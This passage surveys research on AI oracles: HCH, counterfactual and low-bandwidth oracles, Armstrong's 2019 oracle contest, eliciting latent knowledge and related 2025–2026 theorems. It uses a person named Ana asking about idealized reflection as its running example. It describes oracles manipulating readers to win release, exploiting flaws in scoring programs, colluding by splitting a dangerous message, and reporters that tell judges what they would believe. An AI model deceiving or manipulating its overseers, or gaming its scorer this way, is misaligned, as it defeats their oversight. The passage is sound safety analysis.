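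Error correction can work extremely well under the right conditions. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time. With 20 disks it takes 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. They made every move a separate task and asked a language model for it repeatedly, until one answer was *k* votes ahead of any other. With a right answer of probability *q* and a single wrong alternative, the right one wins with probability

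*q*^*k* / (*q*^*k* + (1 − *q*)^*k*)

If *q* = 0.99 and *k* = 4, a vote goes wrong about once in 100 million steps, so a million steps will probably contain no errors. If *q* = 0.4, voting reduces the chance of a right answer from 40% to about 16%. The method works only if no wrong answer is more likely than the right one, so it fails for an answer like *V*, which is dangerous because people give it more often than the right one. Meyerson and colleagues also took the division into steps as given, but Ana would have to work out how to divide a moral question herself.

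Christiano's fallback was to allow only well-founded questions, meaning that every chain of questions ends in ones the person answers alone. This prevents an answer from supporting itself, but a persuasive error at the end of a chain can still spread to the answers that depend on it.

### Humans consulting HCH

In January 2016, Christiano gave a version of the idea a shorter name, HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH" that Yudkowsky had suggested. *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), a later reposting, describes a man named Hugh who has a machine that answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. Christiano called HCH the best way he knew to specify "a human's enlightened judgment" precisely, though he thought it had plenty of problems.

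People usually picture HCH as a tree. Ana splits her question into parts and sends each part to a copy, who splits it again, until the parts are easy enough to answer directly. If every copy just passes the question on, no one answers it. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026), which formalizes programs that call themselves, likewise leaves the output undefined when the calls never return. When a reader pointed out that HCH might have many fixed points, including one that brainwashes its user, Christiano agreed that it isn't uniquely defined unless the questions are well-founded. He said that ruling out a bad solution takes work, and that he wouldn't count on a method magically finding the right one.

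Limiting the number of levels makes the answer unique. The copies at the bottom work alone, the next level consults them, and so on up to Ana. One reader asked what ten levels could achieve if each person had one day and ten questions. Such a tree has about 1.1 billion people, who together think for three million years. Christiano guessed that the tree could get from no knowledge of calculus to roughly general relativity, at least if people could also pass each other pointers to stored material. He added that most people were less optimistic. The reader replied that a day isn't even enough to become fluent in calculus.

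With HCH, Ana would ask the oracle a different question: *What would I answer within three days if I could consult a machine that answers as I would with the same machine?* The deliberation no longer needs the quiet town, its library or the voting rule, and no copy spends centuries missing her children. Other choices matter more, such as the day on which the model captures Ana. If she is tired and irritable that day, every copy in the tree starts out that way. Somebody still has to set the time limit and the number of questions each copy may ask.

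The oracle could predict the verdict of the ideal tree, which nobody will ever observe, or it could use what Christiano calls HCHᴾ, in which a predictor *P* predicts what a person would say after consulting HCHᴾ. Each of *P*'s predictions concerns a few days of a real person's work, so people can test some of them. Christiano expected HCHᴾ to make worse predictions than the best direct forecast of HCH, but to be easier to build. HCHᴾ can't be more capable than *P*, and he suspected it would be less capable.

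A copy might also decline to answer the question. *Epistemology of HCH* extends an argument about AI debate to HCH. By this argument, an altruistic copy that thinks its reply will influence important decisions may send the most valuable information it has, whatever the question was. Ana might ask about the far future and receive advice on curing a disease.

By 2025, there was still little evidence of how capable such trees are. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) lists iterated amplification, a training method meant to approximate HCH, among techniques that nobody had yet evaluated on realistic tasks. The research organization Ought had tried small versions with real people, including one in which participants judged claims about film reviews after seeing a single step of the argument. *Epistemology of HCH* points out that such experiments test what the arrangement can do, on the assumption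 that its answers are the ones people want.

### Short thoughts as a substitute for 10,000 years

Some discussions of HCH treat it as a stand-in for one person who thinks for a very long time, say 10,000 years. In an online exchange, one participant saw no reason to expect the two to give similar results, and compared HCH to an infinite bureaucracy in which nobody thinks for long. A defender gave the example of choosing where to live. One person with plenty of time could visit every neighbourhood in hundreds of cities, while many copies could each check one feature of one neighbourhood and pass their judgments upwards.

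This works for choosing a house because the buyer already knows roughly what matters in one. Ana, by contrast, doesn't know how much distant people matter, and she may not be able to divide that question into parts without first taking a view on it. Some changes of mind also seem to require one continuous life. A copy with three days can read about raising a child or growing old, but Sobel argued that reports of a life may leave out what only living it would reveal. Consultation also can't supply facts that the copies have no way to obtain.

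Other participants answered that the comparison with long thought was only an aid to intuition. It would be enough for their purposes if a large team of copies without expertise could match an expert, for example in drafting a contract. That may be enough for supervising an AI, but Ana asked what she herself would come to think, and a team of her copies might give a better answer that differs from the one she would reach.

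It is hard to say what would settle the matter, because nobody has ever produced a considered judgment to compare with HCH. *Epistemology of HCH* suggests testing HCH against people's intuitions about enlightened judgment, for instance that it should draw on many perspectives and shouldn't change without new information. But a judgment can be stable without being wise. If Ana copies whatever *J* returns, *J* can keep returning yes forever, because her reply will always match it.

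## Oracles scored only when nobody reads the answer (from 2017)

In 2017, Armstrong and O'Rorke proposed an oracle whose reward never depends on what its readers do, so it can't gain from readers who copy its answers. They called it a counterfactual oracle because its answers describe a world in which nobody has read them.

The 2017 proposal starts from pessimistic assumptions. The oracle's box is perfect, but the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, and at least one of the answers it could print would persuade people to release it. Release brings the highest possible reward, so an ordinary reward-maximizing oracle would print that answer. The designers could remove this incentive by ending every session before anyone read the answer, but then the oracle would also have no incentive to give a useful one.

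### The erasure event

A counterfactual oracle writes its answer, and then a random event determines whether anyone will read it. In most cases, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and people read the answer afterwards. Occasionally, the system hides the answer from everyone, which Armstrong and O'Rourke call an erasure event. An automatic scorer then waits for the actual outcome, compares it with the hidden answer, and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

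Suppose the question asks for a number *F*, such as a share price in three months, and the oracle answers *o*. The scorer pays −(*F* − *o*)², so a perfect answer gets 0 and every other answer gets less. Let *ε* be the probability of an erasure, and let *m* and *v* be the mean and variance of *F* if an erasure happens. The expected reward is

−*ε*[(*o* − *m*)² + *v*]

When an erasure happens, nobody reads *o*, so *m* and *v* don't depend on what the oracle writes. The answer affects only the term (*o* − *m*)², and the best answer is *o* = *m*. The probability *ε* multiplies the whole expression, so it doesn't change which answer is best.

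If people read every answer, the oracle's expected reward has the same form without *ε*, but *m* and *v* depend on *o*. Suppose a forecast that a company's shares will be worthless scares away its investors and customers, and the company goes bankrupt. Then *o*, *m* and *v* are all zero, and the oracle gets a perfect score for a forecast that caused the bankruptcy. A counterfactual oracle gains nothing from scaring people away, because it is scored only when nobody reads its forecast.

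Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated the difference with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 invented companies. If nobody saw the forecast, the companies earned 25, 24 and so on down to 0. If people saw it, a company earned 70% of that amount plus 60% of the network's prediction. The network learned only from forecasts that were erased before anyone saw them. Its error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones. For example, the trained network predicts 6 for a company that would earn 6 if the forecast stayed hidden. If that forecast is published, the company earns 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. The published forecast would have to be 10.5 to come true.

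Ana has less reason than an investor to mind an answer that stops being true once it is public. She wants to know what she would conclude by thinking for herself, and a version of her who had already heard the conclusion from a machine would be a worse guide to that.

### Answers from a short list

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, lets people read every answer but makes the oracle choose from a short list, at the extreme just "yes" or "no". The designers include only answers they are confident won't lead to the oracle's release. To do this, they might estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter ones.

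The reward has to depend on one answer at a time, because a series of harmless answers could add up to a harmful one. Splitting a question between two oracles can cause the same problem. Suppose the designers trust messages of up to 5 bits, and a question has 1,024 possible answers, so an answer takes 10 bits. If they ask each oracle for half of the answer but can't score the first half until they have the second, the oracles could each supply half of a dangerous message.

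The design works badly when giving an answer makes that answer more likely to be true. Suppose that Ana, without hearing from the oracle, has a 55% chance of ending a week of study with a yes. If the oracle tells her yes beforehand, that chance rises to 70%, but if it tells her no, she has an 80% chance of ending with a no. An oracle rewarded for matching her verdict does better by saying no, even though she was more likely to reach a yes on her own.

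It is more useful for choices that people can judge afterwards. For example, they could fund the research project the oracle picks and another chosen at random, then reward the oracle if its pick did better. Ana could give it a list of 50 books, read its pick and a random one, and reward it if its pick helped her more. This would help her reflect without telling her what she would conclude. But it would also reward the oracle for picking a book that only felt helpful.

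### Paying people for good questions

In *Contest* (2019), Stuart Armstrong offered $1,000 for questions that were both safe and useful, to find out what such restricted machines would be good for. He offered $350 for the best question to each design and $300 for interesting ideas that didn't quite work. Entrants had to say how long the oracle's session would last and how to calculate the reward by the end of it. Some ignored this, so Armstrong reminded them in *Under a week left to win $1,000! By questioning Oracle AIs* (2019) that every question must come with an automated way of checking the answer.

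The rule excludes many of the questions people would most like to ask. One entrant in *Contest* proposed asking "What is good?" A reader replied that scoring an answer would already require a definition of good, and that if anyone found one, an AI could use it to judge the answers.

*Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* (2020) announced that Wei Dai had won the prize for counterfactual oracles. His winning idea was to ask the oracle what people would have achieved if they had done the work themselves. One of his entries asked for the best posts that would appear on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, during some future period. If an erasure happens, the researchers write their posts as usual without ever seeing the prediction. At the end of the period, a program compares the predicted posts with the ones that readers voted highest. If there is no erasure, the researchers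 can read the predicted posts right away.

People therefore have to do the work only when an answer is erased. If erasures have a probability of 1% and each question stands for a month of work, people who ask 100 questions can expect to do about one month of work and read about 99 months' worth of predicted results. They can't skip the month of work, though. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's example, someone asks whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is useful only if doctors would really test the treatment after an erasure, because otherwise there is no result for the oracle to predict.

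Wei Dai thought his entry was fairly safe because it would show researchers only posts like those they would have written anyway. But he saw that the oracle might score higher by exploiting a flaw in the program that compares the posts than by predicting accurately, in which case people might have to use a cruder comparison that is harder to exploit. Another participant asked what would happen if another AI had written some of the future posts to manipulate readers. Wei Dai suggested predicting a private forum inside a research team instead.

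### What Ana could ask

Ana could ask the oracle what weight, from 0 to 1, she would give to people in the far future after a week of study. She promises that if the system hides the answer, she will take a week off to read and then enter her own number, which the scorer will compare with the oracle's. If the system doesn't hide the answer, she reads it and skips the week of study.

She could also ask about a panel. One contest entry used Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, in which 99 randomly selected citizens met regularly to hear from experts and the public on issues including abortion. Before such an assembly meets, a counterfactual oracle could predict how its members will vote, and the scorer could check the prediction against the count. The entrant presented this as a way to learn what a society would think given enough time and focus, but did not claim the result would be superhuman. Ana's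 panel could spend a year on the far future and publish a report. An erasure would then take up a year of many people's time, so she would want erasures to be rare or the panel to be useful for other reasons.

Another entry in *Contest*, submitted without a scoring rule, came very close to an idealized-reflection question. In it, the questioner asks what view they would hold on some problem after a decade of thought. In principle, the answer could be scored by having the person think about the problem for ten years if an erasure happened, then write down a view. But the scorer would have to keep working throughout, and the person would have to spend the ten years that asking was supposed to save.

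Ana's original question has no such rule, because nobody will build the town, so after an erasure the scorer would have nothing to compare the answer with. Ana could appoint philosophers to enter the verdict they found most plausible, but the oracle would then score best by predicting their verdict, and Ana would learn what the philosophers think her copies would say.

An oracle trained on deliberations lasting weeks or years would still give an answer if asked about one lasting a millennium. Its training would have rewarded it for correctly predicting the conclusions of deliberations that took place, and the designers would have to hope that what it learned also applies to one that will never happen.

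### A thousand years in weekly steps

A thousand years contain about 52,000 weeks, and the scorer can handle a week. So Ana might ask one oracle for the notes she would write after a week of study. A second oracle would receive those notes and predict what she would write if she read them and studied for the rest of another week, and so on. If an erasure hid one of the answers, Ana would read the previous notes, do that week herself, and pass her own notes to the next oracle.

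Another contestant, sandfort, suggested running many low-bandwidth oracles in sequence and stopping at the first erasure. With an erasure probability of 0.1%, a series of 100 questions would finish without interruption about 90% of the time, but a series of 52,000 almost never would. If Ana instead continues after each erasure, she can expect to do only about 52 weeks of real study for a thousand predicted years.

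The scores don't cover everything Ana needs. Each compares one predicted week with one real week, and none compares the last set of notes with the conclusion of someone who has thought for a thousand years. Suppose each prediction overstates the weight she gives people in the far future by 0.00001, and later weeks don't correct the error. After 52,000 steps, the total error is 0.52, more than half the scale. Under the squared-error rule, each weekly error lowers the reward in a scored week by only 0.0000000001, too little to notice amid the ordinary variation in what Ana writes.

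The notes may also become too strange for today's Ana to follow. If this has happened by week 40,000, a perfectly accurate oracle will predict that she spends that week confused.

The participant evhub proposed a branching version, similar to the recursive consultation in Christiano's scheme. If an erasure hides the answer to a question, a person answers that question with the oracle's help on smaller ones, and the scorer measures how close the oracle's answer came to the person's. In the thread under *Contest*, Wei Dai objected that this again lets the oracle influence the person, who reads its answers to the smaller questions. The oracle could word those answers to make the person's final answer easier to predict. Another reader pointed out that an answer that everyone who reads it repeats, like Christiano's "virus", would get a perfect score.

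Christiano replied that an oracle trying only to do well on the current question has no reason to shape its answer for the sake of another, and that if it has other goals, the design has problems anyway. Wei Dai thought it still mattered whether the questions formed a sequence or a tree. In a sequence, a manipulative answer can change which questions come later, but in a tree it can also make a given question easier. Christiano didn't see why that difference should matter much.

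evhub considered paying the reward only when the system had hidden the answers to all the smaller questions as well. Wei Dai pointed out that people would then have to do the entire tree by hand. If each person asks ten smaller questions and there are three levels below the first, that comes to 1,111 answers, or about 21 years of work at a week each. With five levels it is 111,111 answers and more than 2,000 years. He wondered what the tree added, since people could just think normally for a while, write down their thoughts and let the oracle predict the result.

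evhub then suggested adjusting the scores so that those within a tree sum to zero, which would leave the oracles nothing to gain by helping each other. But he conceded that the adjustment to each score doesn't depend on the answer it applies to. Standard training, which changes a network step by step in whatever direction improves its score, would therefore proceed exactly as before.

### How readers get back into the scored case

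Even a single question can go wrong if people are impatient. Suppose an erasure hides the first oracle's answer, so Ana asks a second oracle the same question and reads its answer. If the first oracle can foresee this, its best answer describes a world in which she has read the second oracle's answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore forbid asking again after an erasure. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* says people probably wouldn't comply, since they wanted the answer and could easily ask again in other words.

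Other people's oracles cause the same problem. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* describes a case in which OpenAI and DeepMind each ask a counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its own forecast but people did read the other company's. One of the invented companies from the experiment, which would earn 6 with no forecast, shows what can follow. Assume that when one oracle's forecast is hidden, the public reacts to the other's in the usual way. If the second oracle predicts 6, the first should predict 7.8. The second should then predict 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 7.8 = 8.88, and the forecasts keep rising towards 10.5. That is the self-fulfilling forecast, which an oracle that accounted for its readers' reactions could have chosen, even though each of these oracles ignores the effect of its own forecast.

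Ana can protect a week of study by promising not to consult any oracle that week. Protecting a year-long panel is harder, because its members would also have to avoid newspapers that quote oracles.

cousin_it, another contestant, found a more alarming route. He had proposed that if the oracle stays silent, its users should wait a week and then write the most useful message they can to their past selves. The oracle predicts this message, so in the usual case they get it a week early. But people in the erased week may be reading predictions from another oracle about the week after, and so on into the future. If a hostile AI would arise somewhere along the line, it could influence the messages, and each oracle would faithfully predict what the next one passed back. The present could then receive instructions that help to create the hostile AI. Armstrong gave cousin_it $150 for this, more than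 any other runner-up received.

The discussion produced a partial remedy. Whenever an erasure hides the answer of an oracle that predicts *N* days ahead, its users stop consulting oracles for *N* days, and insurance compensates them for the inconvenience. This breaks the chain, but a hostile AI that arises within the *N* days can still influence the predicted outcome. Longer deliberations may be wiser, but they also leave more time for interference. The risk may be small for a week of Ana's study, but if she asks what she would think after ten years, the oracle has to predict an Ana who has lived through whatever AI does in the meantime.

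### Predicting an unread answer while knowing people will read it

*Underspecification of Oracle AI* distinguishes two properties an oracle can have. A counterfactual oracle makes predictions about a world that its answer doesn't influence. A "consequence-blind" oracle ignores every connection between its answer and the world. An oracle with only the first property could answer a question about the case where nobody reads its answer, while knowing that people probably will read it and choosing its words with them in mind. The paper's example is a person who says who would win a fight between Harry Potter and Superman, but chooses the answer that will impress their friends.

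The formula for the expected reward seems to exclude this, since readers never affect the reward, but only if the oracle is trying to maximize its reward for the present question and nothing else. If training produces an oracle that cares about its total score over many questions, it might give a slightly worse answer today if the people who read it will ask easier questions tomorrow. It could lose a little in the rare case where its answer is erased and gain much more later.

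Whether training would produce such an oracle is unclear. During the contest, Christiano objected that even if manipulation doesn't help an oracle get a high reward, it doesn't follow that the oracle won't manipulate anyone. He wanted an argument that training will find a model with the desired property. evhub was more pessimistic, and expected that most systems that learn to pursue their own goals would care about more than the erased case. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* considers it plausible that training would produce an oracle that treats each question separately, but says that nobody can guarantee this or test for it with current methods.

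It also considers an oracle that doesn't realize people will see its predictions. Such an oracle couldn't plan around its readers, but it might work out that it is a predicting machine from ordinary facts, such as that machines can make predictions. The oracle could instead predict a world in which no oracles can exist, but nobody knows how to train for that, because no such world exists to score the predictions against.

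The erasure is still useful despite these worries. An oracle rewarded for persuading its readers has a direct reason to manipulate them, and the erasure removes that reason. The remaining risk comes from any other goals the oracle may have learned, and from the scorer, which must not be fooled by a clever answer that nobody else is allowed to inspect.

### From hidden answers to disinterested predictors

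By 2025, the idea of an unread answer had become part of a larger proposal for a "Scientist AI", which would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals in it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) suggests asking this system how likely an event is on the assumption that its output has no influence, for instance because someone deletes it at once. A second copy of the system could then assess, without changing the answer, whether showing it to people would do harm.

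The assumption must not contradict the system's training data. The probability of *B* given *A* is

P(*B* | *A*) = P(*A* and *B*) / P(*A*)

and this is undefined if P(*A*) is zero. Suppose Ana asks about copies that scientists made from a scan of her brain this morning, and the data show that nobody scanned her. Then any number would pass as an answer. She could avoid the contradiction by asking about a scan that somebody might make one day, but that scan would copy an older Ana.

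Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that people who ask an oracle a question intend to read the reply, so an answer that assumes nobody will read it describes a situation they won't be in. He would rather have the oracle predict what happens after people read its answer. But then, as with the share price forecast, more than one answer may come true. If a founder asks how likely her company is to succeed, announcing 10% may discourage her investors enough to make 10% correct, while announcing 90% may make 90% correct. The oracle's choice between these numbers would then affect the company's chances.

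Heitzig's solution is for the oracle to report a set of probabilities determined by a fixed rule, which leaves the oracle nothing to choose. The set is the smallest one that contains exactly the probabilities that could result from people adopting some part of it. Suppose Ana has a 40% chance of concluding yes if she hears nothing, and a chance of 0.3 + 0.5*p* after hearing a range with upper end *p*. Starting from 0.4, her chance rises to 0.5, then 0.55, and so on towards 0.6, where it stops changing. If the oracle reports only intervals, its answer is 40% to 60%, which runs from her chance if she hears nothing to the chance she would reach if she kept asking and reacting.

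His objection is convincing for the founder, who wants to know what will happen to her actual company. It is weaker for Ana, provided she wants to know what she would conclude without help. If she asks what she will do with her savings after reading the answer, the objection is as convincing for her as it is for the founder.

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) aim to train a predictor that has no stake in the effects of its answers. They describe earlier work on oracles as trying to contain a superintelligence that already existed, whereas they want to prevent an AI from developing preferences. Their predictor learns from a fixed collection of statements. Training never takes into account what happened after people read its predictions, so none of them need to be hidden. The collection distinguishes facts from reports of what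 somebody claimed, so a text in which a philosopher says people in the far future matter counts as evidence about the philosopher. Separate software can withhold an answer if the predictor estimates that releasing it would be too likely to cause harm.

Bengio and colleagues argue that, under certain assumptions about training, such a predictor is unlikely to be dangerous, because a dangerous one would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and training wouldn't reward that. They haven't finished a method for sorting statements into facts and claims. Their safety argument also doesn't cover harm from honest mistakes, including those caused by too little data.

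Ana's question is likely to produce that kind of mistake. A predictor of this type doesn't need a scorer for each question, so it could give her a probability that her 100 copies would say yes after a thousand years. But it would have to base that probability on its starting assumptions and on records of people who thought for a few decades at most. If the probability were wrong, further training would be unlikely to correct it, because the collection will never include a record of the town.

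## Why the answers cannot be checked (from 2020)

If a predictor is wrong about Ana's town, no observation will ever correct it. In *Inaccessible Information*, Christiano (2020) described a much wider class of facts with this problem. His example is a model trained to predict what a woman called Alice will say next. Its trainers can compare each prediction with what she says. To predict well, the model may build a detailed picture of her thoughts, because they explain her words. But the trainers can't see her thoughts, so they can't reward the model for describing them correctly.

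Christiano calls information accessible if people can check it directly or get it by transfer. A direct check can use other accessible information, and one test at any point in training is enough. Transfer works when the simplest model that answers the checkable questions correctly also correctly answers a question people can't check. For example, if the simplest way to predict tomorrow were a complete physical simulation, the same simulation could keep running and predict next year. Information is inaccessible if people can't reach it by repeating these two steps.

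The question "What is Alice thinking?" may fail on both counts. Nobody can observe her thoughts directly, and a model can predict her words without the extra machinery for translating its representation of her mind into plain English. Christiano gives similar examples. It is easier to check what your bank statement shows than to establish how much money you really have. You can also tell whether an argument convinces you, but a convincing argument may still be wrong.

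Ana can't check the oracle's answer directly, because people can't create the conditions it describes. She can only rely on transfer, meaning that an oracle that correctly predicts her opinions a week, a month and a year ahead might also be right about year 1,000. Christiano called such transfer "dicey", and he didn't know whether even ordinary long-term forecasts were accessible. A reader objected that transfer helps little even where it works, because nobody can tell a correct transfer from an incorrect one. So the copies' verdict could count as accessible under Christiano's definition without Ana ever being able to know it.

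Another reader, who was more hopeful, often thought of the goal as approximating what a person would say after thinking for a long time. What a person would say is at least somewhat accessible, and the rest is a bet that human reasoning still works when repeated over long periods. Ana needs that bet to succeed, and she also needs the oracle to keep predicting her accurately for as long as the reasoning continues.

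A third reader asked Christiano whether a person's preferences on reflection might be inaccessible too, and he said yes. Even the short-term version depends on how good a situation really is. That depends on things like whether somebody is manipulating the person, which the person may be unable to find out.

### Two reporters with the same score

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) turned this into the research problem of how to train a model to report what it believes, including about things its trainers can't check. In its main example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the vault's camera would show under each plan it might carry out. Some plans keep the diamond safe. Others let a thief take it but leave the camera showing a diamond, so a Last Judge who saw only the video would approve both kinds of plan. But the AI has to account for the tampering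 somewhere in its calculation to predict the video correctly.

The trainers therefore add a reporter, a second part of the model that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train it on simple cases, where they are sure of the answer. Two very different reporters would do well:

- The direct translator takes the predictor's picture of the room and puts it into human terms.
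- The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video, and says that.

In the simple cases, people are right, so both reporters give the same answers and get the same score. They differ only when a thief fools the camera, and then the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe. If the trainers mislabel even one case, the human simulator scores higher, because it copies their mistake.

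A human simulator would give Ana the verdict she would find most believable. If she half suspects that wise people end up caring about the distant future, it would tell her that her copies would end up caring about it too. She would then mistake her own current hunch for the result of a thousand years of thought.

Christiano and colleagues tried many ways of getting training to produce a direct translator instead of a human simulator. For example, trainers could penalize complicated reporters, since a human simulator has to contain a model of how people draw conclusions. But that model stays the same size however detailed the predictor becomes, while a direct translator gets more complicated. If the predictor tracks atoms, a reporter that translates its picture into "there are two people in the room" may have to be more complicated than one that imitates a person. The researchers found a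 possible failure for each method they considered. Christiano still put the chance that a fully reliable solution exists at about 50%.

### Whether the oracle has anything to report

In the vault example, the AI has worked out the truth because the truth affects the video. Christiano and colleagues' test for whether a model clearly knows something it isn't reporting requires that the hidden fact have observable effects and matter to how well the model does in training. Nobody builds the town, so the copies' verdict has no effects and doesn't matter to the oracle's training score. Training therefore gives the oracle no reason to have formed a belief about the verdict. When Ana asks, the oracle has to make an estimate on the spot from beliefs it formed for other purposes. An honest oracle can report that estimate, but it has no hidden knowledge of the verdict for better training to draw out.

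Christiano and colleagues also exclude questions like hers from the problem. They want answers to questions whose meaning is already clear, such as whether the people on camera are alive. The question "How good are the consequences of this action?" is far outside that scope, partly because the answer may depend on concepts that nobody has yet.

Their plan for using such an AI does not require a long forecast. A person considers the versions of themselves who might exist in 24 hours, asks the AI mundane questions about each, and picks the one they would most trust to decide. That version picks a successor in the same way, and so on. Small errors could build up along this chain, as they can in anyone's life. As in Christiano's plan to let real people deliberate, the AI has to predict only roughly what the person will eventually think. So Christiano and colleagues could solve their whole problem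 without having an answer for Ana.

### Two oracles that agree for a year

Suppose Ana can consult two oracles, A and B, which make the same forecasts for every deliberation of up to a year. For her town, A gives a 90% chance of yes and B gives 20%. A assumes that the copies' opinions keep changing as they did in the early years. B assumes that after a few centuries people tire of defending any position and give it up. Nobody can check which assumption is right, because no volunteer has lived for centuries.

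Ana starts out thinking that A and B are equally likely to have the right theory. After each test, she should update her odds like this:

odds on A after the test = odds on A before × P(result | A) / P(result | B)

The two oracles gave every result the same probability, so the fraction is always 1. After 10,000 tests the odds are still even, and her overall probability of a yes is

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55

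If she had begun with 80% confidence in A, she would have started at 0.76 and stayed there however strict the tests were, even with an automatic scorer and hidden answers.

Testing does help Ana get rid of bad oracles. If a third oracle began with the same share of her trust as A and B and then failed, their shares would each rise from a third to a half, but she would still trust A and B equally. Tests can also settle a disagreement about the year 1,000 if the forecasts already differ in the first year. Suppose one oracle expects 1% of people who say yes to change their minds each year, and another expects 2%. Among 1,000 volunteers who say yes, the first would expect about 10 changes in the first year and the second about 20, and Ana could probably tell which forecast was closer.

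Preferring the simpler theory, as scientists often do, could mislead her. A's theory looks simpler because nothing special happens in later centuries. But suppose a child is 110 cm tall at five and grows 6 cm a year until ten. The simplest rule that fits those years predicts a height of 3.2 metres at forty. People know this is wrong because they have seen adults, but she can't check A's theory the same way because nobody has seen a thousand-year-old mind.

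### What the 2026 theorem rules out

Friedl, Ward and colleagues formalized the problem of the two reporters in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (June 2026), using causal influence diagrams. These diagrams show facts about the world as circles, an AI's decisions as squares and its score as a diamond, with arrows for what influences what. In a diagram of Ana's case, the copies' verdict is a circle and the oracle's answer is a square. The score depends on the answer and on the opinion of whoever judges it. No arrow runs directly from the verdict to the score, because the judge can't see the verdict.

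An honest answer here is the one the AI considers most probable. An AI is "robustly capable" in some range of conditions if it gets the best possible expected score in all of them. The main theorem then rests on three assumptions:

- The judge scores each answer by their own best guess about the truth.
- The judge is never wrong in training, but would be wrong in some conditions outside it.
- The training method is indifferent, meaning that it may produce any AI that is robustly capable in the training conditions.

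Friedl and colleagues prove that such a method may produce an AI that says whatever the judge would believe. In training, where the judge is always right, an AI that always aims to match the judge would give the same answers as an honest one and get the same top score. A method that looks only at behaviour therefore cannot distinguish the two. Outside training, the AI would repeat the judge's mistakes.

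This result is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The theorem rules out a guarantee of honesty, but it doesn't estimate how often training would go wrong. It also depends mostly on the assumption that training doesn't favour any model over another with the same score. Real training methods do, and they might happen to favour honest models. Christiano and colleagues couldn't say which of their two reporters ordinary training would produce.

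A companion theorem applies when the judge makes mistakes in training that the AI can learn to predict. Under some further conditions, including that the answer affects nothing except the score, every robustly capable AI is then dishonest. Ana could easily be such a judge. Suppose she always says that a good argument changed her mind, when often a persistent friend did. An oracle trained on her labels will score best by saying it was the argument, whatever its own estimate is.

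An AI can still be trained to answer honestly when the score depends on the truth. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a football referee who earns a reward for every call that an infallible video check confirms after the match. His best strategy is to report what he thinks most likely happened, even though he will sometimes be wrong. He may still have this incentive if the check makes errors he can't predict. The theorem also doesn't rule out training methods that use more than behaviour, such as examining the AI's internal workings.

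The theorem assumes that people and the AI divide the world into the same variables and that each question refers unambiguously to one of them, which makes the problem easier than it really is. Ana's question meets the second assumption only once she has specified her town completely. The theorem also concerns answers that name a single value. Some scoring rules reward a forecaster for reporting honest probabilities, but applying them requires knowing what happened.

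### Questions with known answers

Ana could first test the oracle on questions she can already answer. She might withhold ten years of her diaries from it and ask how her opinions changed over that time. The oracle will do badly if it models her poorly or if its answers are more flattering than what she wrote.

The best test questions are those where the truth would surprise the judge. Suppose Ana remembers that a book changed her mind about religion, but the diaries show that it was a quarrel. If the oracle names the quarrel without having seen the diaries, it isn't just reporting what she would believe without them, but it might still be reporting what she would believe after reading them. Giving the judge better evidence makes the two kinds of reporter agree on more questions, but they can still differ on questions that the best available evidence can't settle.

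*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes an attempt to get past this problem. During training, the trainers tell the model how good the oversight is, which varies from poor to good. In use, they ask it to answer as if an ideal evaluator were judging. They hope the model has learned how the right answer changes as the judge improves, and can follow that trend beyond any real judge. In Ana's case, the range might run from Ana when tired to Ana with her diaries and a month to think. The ideal evaluator of her question would have to know what happens in the town, and the trainers could again only hope that what the model learned from a well-rested Ana transfers to that evaluator.

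### Consistency

Even if nobody can check an answer, people can check whether several answers are consistent. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr tried this in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) on systems whose individual judgments are hard to assess. One was Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays better than people and rates positions from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). If a position has no pawns and no castling, rotating or mirroring the board doesn't change who should win. In 200,000 such positions, Leela's ratings of equivalent boards differed by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of cases, and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. In each of these cases at least one rating must be wrong, but the check doesn't show which.

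Better play made these failures rarer, but not very quickly. When Leela searched eight times as many positions before giving a rating, failures fell by a factor of 3 to 6.6. A search designed to find failures found up to nine times more than random sampling. GPT-4, a language model from 2023, was much less consistent. It sometimes predicted that a sporting record would get worse in a later year, which is impossible.

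Ana could ask for the probability that at least 51 of her copies say yes, and later for the probability that at least 67 do. If the second number is higher, the oracle has made a mistake. This would catch a careless oracle, or one that makes up each answer separately.

An oracle that made up one detailed history of the town and answered every question from it would pass the consistency checks. A and B would both pass too, since 90% and 20% can each belong to a consistent set of forecasts. Christiano and colleagues suspect that a model can always find a way to look consistent without being honest. They point out that otherwise consistency checks alone would be enough to determine the truth.

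Ana also has to be careful about what she rephrases. Professional philosophers gave different answers to the same problem depending on its wording, and her copies may too. If she rewords the question the copies have to answer, an accurate oracle may well change its forecast. The forecast should stay the same only if she rewords her description to the oracle while keeping the set-up and the copies' question the same.

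### Proofs and debates

Mathematicians can use an oracle without trusting it, because they can check its answers. Finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051 takes a while by hand, but anyone can confirm in a minute that 83 × 97 works. Similarly, a proof that takes years to find may take only an afternoon to check, and a bad proof will fail the check whether or not its source is honest.

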